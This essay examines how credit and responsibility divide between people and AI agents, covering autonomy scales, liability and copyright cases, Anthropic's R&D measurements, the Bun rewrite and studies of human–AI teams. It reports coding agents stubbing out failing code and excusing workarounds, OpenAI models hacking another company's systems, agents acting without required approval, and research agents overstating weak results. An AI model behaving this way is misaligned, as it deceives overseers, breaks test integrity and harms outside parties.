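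According to SAE's summary chart of driving automation, people at Level 2 are driving even if their feet are off the pedals and they aren't steering, but at Level 3 they aren't driving, even if they are sitting in the driver's seat. The steering wheel and pedals might move in exactly the same way at both levels, but at Level 3 the automated system, rather than the person, has to detect a child running into the road.

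A system's level depends on what its maker intends it to do, not on how well it does it, so a good Level 2 system could crash less often than a poor Level 3 one. The scale also assigns duties that people may fail to carry out. Someone who has been reading, for example, may struggle to work out what is happening and take control within ten seconds, in which time a car at 100 kilometres an hour travels about 280 metres.

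Lawmakers have begun to base legal responsibility on this distinction. The UK government planned to bring the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 fully into force in 2027. Under the Act, the person in the driver's seat generally won't be guilty of offences arising from how the car drives while an approved self-driving system is in control. A company will be responsible for how the system behaves.

### Grading AI agents by what the user does

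*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng and colleagues, 2025) grades AI agents in a similar way and names each level after the user's role. At the first level, the user is an operator who directs everything the agent does. At the second, the user is a collaborator who shares the planning and the work and can take over at any point. At the third, the agent leads and consults the user for expertise and preferences.

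At the fourth level the user is an approver, and the agent returns to the user only when it fails, reaches something risky or needs permission. Feng and colleagues put the coding agent Devin at this level. At the fifth, the user is an observer who can read the agent's logs and press an emergency off switch but, like the train passenger beside the emergency brake, can't otherwise intervene.

Level names can be confusing because different scales use the same name for different roles. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares Feng and colleagues' scale with an earlier one by Morris and colleagues, who named the levels after the role of the AI. Morris and colleagues' "consultant" is an AI system that helps only when a person calls on it, whereas Feng and colleagues' consultant is a person, and the agent is in charge. Morris and colleagues use "tool" only for the level just above no AI, where a person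 fully controls the task.

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a choice designers make, separate from how capable the agent is. The same model can be at the first level of their scale in one program and the fifth in another. The scale is useful for deciding what safeguards an agent needs, but it is a poor guide to whose ability produced the result, because an agent that asks permission before every step might still do all the difficult thinking.

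At the fourth level, as in Level 3 driving, people may stop paying attention. Feng and colleagues list "meaningless approvals" as an open problem. If an agent asks for permission 200 times a day and the user spends three seconds on each request, she is formally an approver but spends only ten minutes a day checking the work.

### The crane driver at the Liverpool docks

In *Mersey Docks and Harbour Board v Coggins and Griffith (Liverpool) Ltd* (1946), the House of Lords had to decide who employed a crane driver, and so who had to pay for his negligence. The Board had hired out a mobile crane, with its driver, to stevedores, a firm that loaded ships. The driver carelessly injured a man who, according to Lloyd's Law Reports, was checking cargo for another company. The Board paid the driver's wages, but the hire contract made him the stevedores' employee.

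The stevedores told the driver what to move and where to put it, but they didn't direct how he worked the controls. He said in evidence, "I take no orders from anybody". The Lords decided that the Board was still responsible for him. Lord Porter explained that an employer had to control the method as well as the task.

According to Brightmine's *Employment law cases*, the stevedores would have been responsible for a different accident with the same crane if the negligence had been in how they used it. For instance, if they had told the driver to swing a load over a crowded quay, the mistake would have been in their part of the job. The Lords' decision therefore connects each kind of mistake to whoever controlled that part of the work, rather than identifying a single party who did the lifting.

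Liability depended on more than control. The Board, as the driver's usual employer, had to prove that responsibility had passed to somebody else, so it would probably have lost a very close case. The contract also couldn't change what the injured man was entitled to. This makes sense if the aim is to protect people who never agreed to the contract, but it means liability doesn't measure each party's contribution.

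Later judges have also moved away from the idea that only one employer can be responsible. In *Viasystems v Thermal Transfer*, a 2005 case about a flooded factory, the Court of Appeal held two firms responsible for the same careless worker because both had been entitled to control him. The victim can then claim the full amount from either firm, though not from both. The two firms' liabilities can therefore add up to more than the loss, just as the shares of credit for a driver and a crane can add up to more than the whole when each is useless without the other.

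Someone who rents an AI agent is in a similar position to the stevedores, because they choose the task but have little control over how the agent does it. The rule in the crane case still wouldn't make the agent's supplier pay for its mistakes, because that rule makes employers answer for negligent employees, and software isn't an employee. A court would have to use other rules, such as those on contracts, defective products or the customer's own carelessness.

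Blaming the software probably won't help a company. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal case, concerned a chatbot that had given a grieving passenger wrong information about discounted fares. The tribunal thought the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. It rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about 800 Canadian dollars.

### Copyright and control over the details

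The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register the copyright in a picture, *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, and named a machine he had built as its only author. The US Copyright Office refused. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court agreed that the author has to be human, partly because copyright law refers to things like an author's lifespan, heirs and signature. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026. Thaler had also argued that he was the author because he made and used the machine, but the appeals court didn't consider this because he had raised it too late. The court therefore didn't decide how much a person has to do to count as an author.

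In January 2025, the U.S. Copyright Office said that copyright protects what an AI system produces only where a human author has determined enough of its expressive elements (*Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report*, 2025). Writing a prompt isn't usually enough. The Office concluded that with generally available technology "prompts alone do not provide sufficient human control" (quoted in IPWatchdog's *Part Two*, 2025).

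The US Copyright Office tested a detailed prompt for a picture of a cat in a robe reading a newspaper. The Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2* explains that the picture included what the prompt specified, but the system determined the cat's breed, colour, size, pose and expression, the clothes under its robe and an out-of-place human hand. The prompt writer chose the subject, but most of what distinguished this picture from others of the same subject came from the system.

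The Office also rejected the argument that repeatedly writing prompts makes someone an author. In 2023 it refused to register a prize-winning picture that the artist Jason Allen had made with at least 624 prompts, unless he gave up any claim to the parts the AI system had generated. Prompting can take days of work, but effort is not the same as control. Someone who throws a handful of dice 624 times and keeps the best throw has worked hard and chosen the result, but hasn't decided how any of the dice would land.

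Photographers can be authors even though they don't draw every detail of their pictures. In 1884 the US Supreme Court upheld the copyright in Napoleon Sarony's portrait of Oscar Wilde because Sarony had arranged the pose, costume, background and light. Some people who commented on the US Copyright Office's plans compared prompting an AI to Jackson Pollock's drip painting, since Pollock couldn't fully predict where the paint would fall. The Office replied that Pollock still chose the colours, layers and texture, and applied the paint with his own movements.

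A person can therefore use AI and still be an author. LexBlog lists three ways: using AI to assist human creativity rather than replace it, putting one's own work into what the system produces, and arranging or changing the output creatively. A novelist who asks an AI for better titles is still the author of her novel. If she asks it for the whole novel and then rewrites one chapter, she might own only that chapter.

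In all of these cases, copyright depends on who determined the details, not on who had the idea, worked hardest or could have made the picture without help.

### Patents and having the idea

In US patent law, the inventor is the person who conceives the invention, which means forming a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working thing. The inventor doesn't have to build it. In 2022, after Stephen Thaler tried to name an AI system as an inventor, a federal appeals court decided that inventors have to be human.

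In February 2024 the US patent office told its examiners to assess inventions made with AI partly by the test for joint inventors, which meant that each human inventor had to have made a significant contribution. In November 2025 the office withdrew this guidance and returned to the ordinary test of conception. It described AI systems as instruments that human inventors use, like laboratory equipment, computer software and research databases.

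This doesn't guarantee that an invention will have a human inventor, even though it seems to support the view that people do the work and machines are their tools. Suppose a chemist asks an AI system for a molecule that blocks a certain protein, and the system supplies a formula and a way to make it. She had the goal, but she learned the complete idea by reading the system's answer. If reading it doesn't count as conceiving it, the invention has no inventor, because the system can't be one. Calling the system an instrument rules it out as a rival inventor, but doesn't settle whether the chemist did enough to be the inventor herself.

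Copyright and patent law can also give opposite answers about the same person. An engineer who thinks of a new hook and has an AI system draw it could be the hook's inventor but not the author of the drawings. The reverse could be true of an illustrator who carefully draws a hook that an AI system designed.

### Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research

AI companies also measure who does the work. In September 2026, Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, published figures about its own research in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* to show outsiders how much AI was doing to build its own next version.

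Anthropic classified its AI research and development on a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that at AL3 the AI does large parts of a task under close human direction, while at AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it can do most of a task from a high-level prompt under human supervision. Claude led 26% of this work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

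At AL4 a person still sets the task, so "leads" does not mean that Claude decides what the company should research. Claude leads in the way that Fontana led the move of the obelisk after the Pope had chosen where to put it.

According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic collected about 15,000 research tasks from its work records and sorted them into 542 nodes, from broad kinds of work to narrow ones. Claude then investigated how staff and AI did these tasks, and a separate copy of Claude judged how automated they were.

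Claude rated work done by Claude, so the ratings may be biased. Even a small bias would matter, because at least 64% of the work was rated AL3, just below the AL4 cutoff. If the rater mistook one in ten AL3 tasks for AL4 and made no other mistakes, the true figure would be about 19% instead of 26%. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledged the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work and the lack of a standard method. The company plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures.

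The line between the levels also makes the growth hard to interpret. If a lot of work was just short of AL4 in February, a moderate improvement could have moved much of it across the line at once. The growth therefore doesn't show that Claude was doing 26 times as much of the research as it had six months earlier.

Software now does much of the supervision as well as much of the work at Anthropic, which has about 30,000 agents working at any one time. Mint reports that software checks every action before an agent carries it out, and that it blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than one billion decisions it analysed in August. Another system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of these reach a human. These figures don't include the checks that employees presumably make on their own agents' work.

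The company has also described the same trend in a way that gives people the credit. In one of its scenarios, reported by The Decoder, companies of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or 100,000. This makes AI sound like a tool that multiplies people's work, rather than the colleague suggested by "Claude leads".

### Half a million lines of code in 11 days

Bun is a widely used program for running and packaging JavaScript code. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, and his team had written most of it in the programming language Zig, in which they kept making memory mistakes that caused crashes. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using Claude to translate 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust, a language that catches many such mistakes automatically. The translation took 11 days in May 2026, with up to about 64 copies of Claude working at once. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the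 code well would have needed about a year.

Sumner spent about three hours working out with Claude how each pattern in Zig should look in Rust, which gave the agents a written guide. He tried the method on three files before using it on all 1,448. One copy of Claude translated each file, two others looked for errors and another corrected them. Sumner watched the results for most of the 11 days.

When something went wrong, he usually changed the agents' instructions rather than correcting the code himself. When the agents were undoing each other's work, he banned the commands that caused it. Later they began replacing code that wouldn't compile with empty placeholders and writing long comments to excuse their workarounds. He told the reviewing agents to reject anything that needed a paragraph to justify it, and this stopped within hours.

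Sumner therefore chose the project's overall steps, while Claude chose nearly all the individual lines. He can't have read them all before accepting them, because the change added just over a million lines, and someone reading one line a second without sleeping would read only about 950,000 in 11 days. He read many himself, checked that the reviewing agents were catching real mistakes, and relied on Bun's existing tests, which made over a million checks on some systems.

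Three engineers working for a year would put in about a hundred times as many days as Sumner did. That ratio doesn't measure how much Claude multiplies an engineer's ability in general. The translation had an unusually clear goal, since the new program had to do what the old one did, and the tests could show whether it did. People had already spent years designing Bun and writing those tests. Work also continued after the 11 days, including 11 rounds of security review and repairs to 19 new faults. The computing would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's usual prices, or about 31 cents per line of the original program.

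The source is another reason for caution. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, so Sumner was describing his employer's product, and the estimate of a year is his own. He admits that his team would never have spent a year on the translation and would have kept fixing faults one by one. But other people can check the main result. Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust files inside the version of Anthropic's coding program on his computer, which suggests that the new Bun was already in everyday use.

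Sumner writes "I rewrote Bun in Rust", and later that Claude wrote about 1,300 lines of code a minute at its peak. These statements don't contradict each other, because he is crediting himself with the project and Claude with the typing.

### The enzyme dispute

Four months later, people argued publicly over a similar question about credit. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* announced that Claude had made a biological discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The scientists had asked for interesting new examples of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. According to Business Today's *Claude finds novel enzyme in DNA*, about 950 agents searched for 21 hours, found more than 200,000 of these enzymes and narrowed them to 20 promising candidates. One agent noticed an unusual pattern of repeated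 DNA next to one of the enzymes. Human scientists did all the laboratory work that followed.

*Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* credits AI agents with the discovery in its title, but its six authors, Yoon and colleagues, are all people. This isn't necessarily inconsistent, because a paper's authors are usually the people who can take responsibility for it, and they aren't always the ones who first noticed something.

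A few days after the announcement, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same system for four years. They hadn't published their findings but had shared some with Claude while using it for their work. According to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), he worried that Anthropic had used this information to train later models. The company replied that it hadn't trained Claude on any user transcripts, that its biologists had no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier published work on the system.

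NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* reports that there is no established evidence that Anthropic used Mestre's work, and Mestre says he can't be sure. If Anthropic did use it, the agents may have found the pattern because something in their training pointed them towards it. Otherwise, Claude could have found the pattern independently, even if Mestre's team found it first.

Mestre had another objection, which would matter even if nothing had leaked. Sabah's *Yapay zekadan "çalıntı bilimsel keşif" iddiası* (2026) reports an interview in which he questioned whether the discovery was "autonomous", because, he said, Claude had received a narrow problem and data that experts had already processed. He is right that people made some important choices, since they decided that this family of enzymes was worth searching, which removed most of biology from the problem. But Yoon and colleagues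 say that their records show Claude finding the pattern by looking directly at the DNA, and nobody had told it to look for repeats. Judged by who chose the steps, the agents did a good deal of the finding after people had chosen where to search.

The search also shows how hard it is to measure a machine's work in human terms. If all 950 agents worked for the full 21 hours, they worked about 20,000 hours in total, or roughly ten years of a full-time job. But according to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Anthropic said an experienced scientist could take weeks to months to do this kind of analysis. The agents finished sooner than a scientist would have, but by this comparison each hour of an agent's work replaced much less than an hour of the scientist's.

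The argument continued in November, when Anthropic reported that some bacteria and viruses have genes for proteins that form vaults, hollow structures previously known from animal and plant cells. Leonard Rome, who discovered vaults in 1986 and had recently become an adviser to the project, was excited by the result. But Qubit's *Az Anthropic mesterséges intelligenciája nekilátott megfejteni a sejtek egyik legnagyobb rejtélyét* (2026) reports that he found it hard to say how much credit belonged to Claude and how much to the company's enormous resources.

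Rome's point applies to the enzymes as well. To find out what Claude added, we would need to see what similar scientists achieved with the same money, data and laboratory but without Claude. *Claude нашёл загадочные клеточные структуры у бактерий и вирусов* (2026) gives narrower comparisons from Anthropic. With Claude's help, the scientists cut the time to purify vaults from three days to 90 minutes, and Claude built a structural model in 34 hours instead of several weeks. These figures suggest Claude made parts of the work much faster, but some of its other ideas led to useless experiments.

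### When nobody gave the order

AI agents have also taken actions that nobody directed. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* mentions OpenAI models that hacked into another company's systems. If a tool is an object that a person directs towards their own end, the models weren't tools while they did this.

An agent that gets around a barrier differs from a broken tool because it has picked steps that suit some goal, even if nobody wanted it to pursue the goal in that way. If a crane's brake fails and its load falls, we still call it a crane, though a broken one. Gravity determines where the load goes, so an engineer can fence off the area below. Barriers against an agent are much harder to design because the agent may look for gaps in them.

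These actions also expose a weakness in grading agents by their design. A company may require a person to approve anything risky an agent does, and call that person an approver. If the agent finds a way to act without asking, the person is at most an observer. The level describes what the designers intended, so somebody still has to check whether the agent stays within it.

Calling an agent a "tool" can still be useful in law, because it keeps responsibility with the people who built the agent or set it to work. The word is more misleading as a description of the danger, because people who think of an agent as a tool may expect it to do nothing while unattended, like a hammer left on a bench overnight.

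### One rewrite, three answers

The translation of Bun shows how much the answers can differ. A manager who measures productivity would credit Sumner, because the company needed only one engineer for work that Sumner thinks would have taken three engineers a year. She might subtract the $165,000 cost of computing, but she wouldn't need to know who wrote any particular line.

A court deciding who the author was would look at the lines of code themselves. Sumner's instructions settled the wording of very few of them, so by the Copyright Office's reasoning he might have only a weak claim to the new wording. But the Rust code follows the old Zig code closely, often with almost the same names and structure, so the people who wrote the Zig, including Sumner, might have a better claim to the result than he has from running the translation. A programmer who left before 2026 and never used Claude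 could be one of the authors.

Suppose a mistake in one line of code shuts down a hospital's booking system. One copy of Claude wrote the line, two more approved it, and perhaps no human read it. A judge deciding who was liable couldn't order Claude to pay, and might not care much whether Sumner or a former colleague was the author. She would want to know who released the program, what promises its licence contained and whether the hospital should have tested it first. The hospital might have to bear the loss even though it had no part in writing the program.

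## What people add to a machine that outperforms them

Sumner clearly added something to the translation of Bun, because when the agents began to go wrong, he changed their instructions. In other jobs it's less obvious that the person adds anything. If a person with a machine does no better than the machine alone, it is hard to call the result multiplied human ability.

A person can match any machine by accepting every answer it gives, but to do better, they have to overrule it when it is wrong.

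### When to overrule a better machine

Suppose an AI system answers 90% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly, a person answers 80% correctly, and their errors are independent.

| | Person right | Person wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 72% | 18% |
| AI wrong | 8% | 2% |

The person and the AI agree on 74% of the questions, which leaves her nothing to decide, and they are both right on 72%. On the other 26%, exactly one of them is right, and she has to pick between the two answers. If she picks correctly in a share *q* of these cases, the pair's accuracy is 72% + 26% × *q*. This is higher than the AI's 90% only if *q* is more than 18/26, or about 69%.

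If she tosses a coin whenever they disagree, the pair gets 85%, better than she would do alone but worse than the AI would. If she always picks the right answer when they disagree, they get 98%.

She gets exactly 69% by always siding with the AI, so to do better she has to recognise the cases where it is wrong. If she overrules it in half of the cases where she is right, she gains 4 percentage points, but she loses all of that gain if she also overrules it in 22% of the cases where she is wrong. The two kinds of case may look the same to her, because in both her answer differs from the AI's.

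This gets harder as the AI improves. If the AI is right 99% of the time, she has to pick correctly in over 96% of their disagreements, and even perfect picks would add only 0.8 percentage points.

A person also adds less when she and the AI make the same errors. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that people and machines may rely on the same literature, datasets and assumptions. Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time and the person 80%, but she gets only a fifth of the AI's wrong answers right, instead of the four-fifths expected if their errors were independent. She then has to pick the right answer in about 86% of their disagreements to match the AI alone, and perfect picks would bring the pair to only 92%.

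*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment in which people had to spot fake hotel reviews and identify birds, using AI that was equally accurate on both tasks. The last two columns of the table are calculated as in the example, assuming independent errors and two possible answers.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together | Correct picks when they disagreed | Correct picks needed to beat the better one |
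|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% | 60% | 69% |
| Birds | 73% | 81% | 90% | 86% | 61% |

Vaccaro and her colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI. Another, simpler reason may be that someone who leans towards their own answer loses little by it if they are better than the AI, but a lot if they are worse.

### Experiments on human–AI teams

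These two tasks fit a wider pattern. Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. They put the 370 resulting comparisons on one scale using Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores.

People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). If only task performance had mattered, it would usually have been better to use just the people or just the AI.

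The average combines two opposite results. The combination beat both people and the AI when people were the better of the two (0.46), but it did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (−0.54). People made the final decision in over 95% of the systems, so they could have accepted the AI's answer, but they often didn't.

The type of task also mattered. When people chose between fixed options, the combination of person and AI did worse than the better of the two alone (−0.27). When they created something, such as a text or an image, it did better (0.19), though there were only 34 such comparisons and the gain could be due to chance. The difference between deciding and creating was too large to put down to chance. Vaccaro and colleagues think this is because creating something often has separate parts, so a person can, for example, supply the idea for a picture and leave the routine details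 to the AI.

Dividing the work could help, but only while the person does some part of it better than the AI. Suppose a job has two parts, and the AI gets the first right 95% of the time and the second 70% of the time, while the person has the opposite strengths. Either alone would get the whole job right about 67% of the time. If each does the part they are better at, they succeed about 90% of the time, and the person never has to guess when the AI is wrong. Only three of the 106 experiments assigned separate parts in advance, too few to show whether it helped.

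These experiments are now old, and most of them didn't use generative AI. Two later papers give reasons to think the result was too pessimistic. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the 2024 analysis found no overall gain or loss when limited to studies from 2022 and 2023. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reviewed the 74 papers behind the analysis and found that most of the research had neglected things that help people learn, such as telling them whether their answers were right. Without that feedback, people can hardly learn when to overrule the AI. Teams that got it seemed to do somewhat better, but the evidence was tentative.

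The newest analysis, by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) in *AutoAnalysis*, looked only at generative AI and drew on 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (−0.35). The second figure is lower than in 2024, but the margins of error overlap, so we can't conclude that teams have got worse.

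Of the 1,955 comparisons in the new analysis, only 171 came from experiments that had also tested the AI alone. The other 91% can show that AI helped people, but not whether people improved on what the AI would have done alone. A study finding that doctors or programmers do better with AI may therefore leave open how well the AI would have done without them.

In the newer experiments, teams did better relative to the stronger partner working alone when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that other features of those experiments may explain this. They also found that AI outperformed people at deciding but was about equal to them at creating. This fits the 2024 result, because it is easier to add to a partner's work when the partner is no better than you.

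The new analysis is itself an example of human–AI work. The researchers chose the question and wrote the rules for including papers, and AI agents searched for papers, read them and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, which they call a sanity check. A second AI system from a different family checked a larger sample and mostly agreed, but models from different families can still make the same mistakes. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, and because peer review takes time, many of the experiments must have used AI that newer models outperform.

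### Human–computer chess teams

Chess had human–computer teams long before generative AI. In 1998, a year after losing to IBM's computer Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov played a match against Veselin Topalov in which both players could consult a computer. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at rapid chess a month earlier. With computers, they drew 3–3. The computers presumably caught the tactical mistakes Topalov would otherwise have made, which removed much of Kasparov's advantage.

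In 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" chess tournament that people could enter with any mixture of players and computers. Several grandmasters took part with strong programs, but two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won with three ordinary computers. Kasparov later wrote that he thought their way of working with the machines had mattered more than chess skill or computing power. For some years people cited the tournament as evidence that a person with a machine would beat a machine alone.

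Chess programs then had known weaknesses, such as blocked positions and long-term plans. A player who knew these weaknesses could tell when to overrule the program, like someone who can recognise the 8% of questions that only she gets right. As programs improved, players had fewer good opportunities to overrule them. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor treated it as settled that the human in such a team should mostly defer to the machine.

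It's hard to show that people now add nothing to chess programs. Players in international correspondence chess can use programs and have days to think about a move, and nearly all the top games end in draws. A person who slightly improved a program's moves would still rarely win, because the opponent's moves would usually be good enough to draw. A better test would start games from positions that favour one side, and compare how often programs win from the better side or draw from the worse one, with and without a person's help.

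The early success of chess teams shows that people can add to a machine that is already better than they are, at least while they know where it is weak. In chess that period lasted perhaps ten or fifteen years. It could be longer in work where conditions keep changing, because situations may keep arising that the machine handles badly.

### Persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor expected trained people to keep up with AI at persuading others to act against their own self-interest, though not at chess. They thought people were already close to the limit of what is possible in this kind of persuasion.

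In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested AI against people ranging from members of the public to champion debaters. In their first three experiments, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy on a scale of 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The table shows how many more points each kind of persuader moved people than the control chat did.

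| Persuaders | Selection and preparation | Shift in opinion |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | Chosen to represent the UK population | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Worked for a fundraising firm and had typically had about 10,000 such conversations | 6.9 |
| 87 selected members of the public | Roughly the best tenth of 1,154 people in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters | Had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition | 8.3 |
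| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | Spent about eight hours with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 |
| AI | Told to persuade by giving information | About 13 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the issues and prepared in advance, and the best could win £1,000. But when the researchers estimated each human persuader's effect separately in the first two experiments, none exceeded the AI average.

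The advantage seems to come from speed. The debaters took a minute and a half to write replies of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When the researchers made the AI write short messages at human speed, it did only as well as the coached debaters. At full speed it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 12 when slowed down, and conversations with more claims changed people's minds more.

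This is good evidence for the view that AI does the same thing as humans, only with more power, because word for word the AI was no better than a well-prepared debater. But it also counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's view that speed is irrelevant in most areas outside chess and a few technical jobs, since speed mattered a great deal in an ordinary text conversation.

Five debaters writing at once could produce about 270 words in a minute and a half, nearly as many as in one of the AI's replies. But they would have to avoid repeating or contradicting each other, and the reader would still have to wait. The experiments tested only single persuaders, so they don't show whether a team could make up the difference.

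In the fourth experiment, people talked to either an AI system or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for Save the Children. Afterwards they could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control chat, the canvassers raised an extra 7p per person and the AI an extra 21p.

Donors acted against their own interest only in the narrow sense that they knowingly gave up money, at most a pound. Most people who donate to a children's charity want to help children, and the donation serves that aim. Persuading people to act against their self-interest normally means getting them to do something that leaves them worse off by their own standards, like handing their savings to a fraudster. Narayanan and Kapoor had made the same point about an earlier study with donations, so they aren't changing the terms of their prediction after losing.

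The result therefore undermines their reason for the prediction, though it doesn't refute the prediction as they worded it. If people are already near the limit of persuasion, AI shouldn't be able to raise three times as much as professionals or move opinions 50% further than elite debaters. People may resist persuasion much more strongly when they have something to lose, but that would be a claim about the listeners, not about how good human persuaders are. Researchers could test it with small sums by paying people for correct quiz answers while a persuader argues for wrong ones.

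The effects had also faded when the researchers contacted people again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. The AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to detect. Neither kind of conversation had a clear effect on donors' willingness to give again. The experiments involved strangers typing to each other, so a trusted friend or a good speaker in the same room might do better than the debaters did.

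The human persuaders in these experiments worked without AI, and the researchers disabled copying and pasting so that they couldn't send AI-written messages. A canvasser allowed to send such messages could have matched the AI by passing on everything it wrote, and might have improved on it by cutting what didn't suit the listener. But she might also have slowed the AI down and lost its advantage.

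### Forecasting

Narayanan and Kapoor made the same prediction about geopolitical forecasting, particularly when AI competes with teams of trained people who have simple automated tools. In early 2026 the evidence still supported them. Metaculus (2026) announced in February that its professional forecasters were ahead of AI, though it projected that AI would overtake them by mid-2027.

AI quickly closed the gap with the best human forecasters. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that in July the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI had matched superforecasters on its set of questions. On 5 September, for the first time, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament with hundreds of entrants. Other AI systems came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth.

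The prediction has held so far, because AI has reached parity with skilled people but has not outperformed them. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, explains that parity means only that their results were statistically indistinguishable. He compares the tournaments to exhibition matches. The Metaculus Cup covers many subjects besides geopolitics, and luck can greatly affect the results of a single season. It also doesn't test AI against a team that shares its research and argues about each answer, which would probably be harder to beat than most of its members.

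AI may also be weaker at some kinds of forecast. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* discusses conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. These matter more to someone who has to make a decision. In a test about a year earlier, AI did much worse on them than on ordinary questions, and the experts the writer spoke to thought it was still behind the best superforecasters.

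The next few years will test Narayanan and Kapoor's view better than the results so far. If people are close to the limit of forecasting accuracy, AI should more or less stop improving at forecasting now that it has caught up with them. If it pulls clearly ahead of teams of superforecasters, people were not as close to the limit as Narayanan and Kapoor think.

A person may still be able to improve on a better AI forecaster by averaging her forecasts with its own, even if she doesn't know when it is wrong. Suppose the AI's probabilities typically differ from the best possible ones by 10 percentage points, the person's differ by 15, and their errors are independent. An average that gives the person 31% of the weight will typically be off by 8.3 points. But if the correlation between their errors is as high as two-thirds, the best weight for the person is zero.

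Top forecasters and AI systems may well make similar errors, because the forecasters already use AI to find information and check their analysis. According to Telling the Future, an AI system can do in half an hour the research that would take its author a week. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. A forecaster who relies on such research will tend to miss whatever the AI missed. To find out what she adds, we would need both her forecasts and the AI's, to see whether including hers makes the average more accurate.

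People also contribute before the AI makes any forecasts. The companies behind the best systems choose which models to combine and which data to buy, and Hindustan Times mentions that Preseen is trying to score pundits' track records. This work takes skill, but it is more like designing a crane than driving one. According to Astral Codex Ten, general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind the specialised systems, so the designers' advantage may not last long.

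### Research without a researcher

A forecast can eventually be checked against what happened, but there is no such check on whether a research project was worth doing. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents could do without a human researcher's judgement. They took the central questions from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. One question was about the "personas" that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when the data in a table differ from what a model has learned to expect.

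For each question, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on AI use, and extra computing for experiments. The papers' original authors then reviewed what the agents wrote.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, fixed faults in rented computers and ran hundreds of experiments. Before the test, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about technical errors had wrongly expected the agents to get stuck on them. But the authors firmly rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6.

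The agents' first ideas were reasonable and resembled the ones the authors had started with. But the agents tried them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, gave up on them too early and presented weak negative results as findings. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both finished with more than half of their AI budget unspent.

People were not the only source of criticism. The agents also had an AI reviewer, which never accepted a draft and raised many of the same objections as the human experts. But the agents were bad at deciding which faults were fatal and what to do about them. They added caveats when they should have started again, and they gave too much weight to a more lenient outside reviewing tool, which had recommended accepting early drafts. The stricter AI reviewer may not have been a good judge either, since both papers were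 poor and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

There are several reasons for caution. Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them and had already answered the questions in their own way. Kapoor and Narayanan are among the paper's many authors, and the paper acknowledges that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way when run on one of the questions, but companies have since released stronger models.

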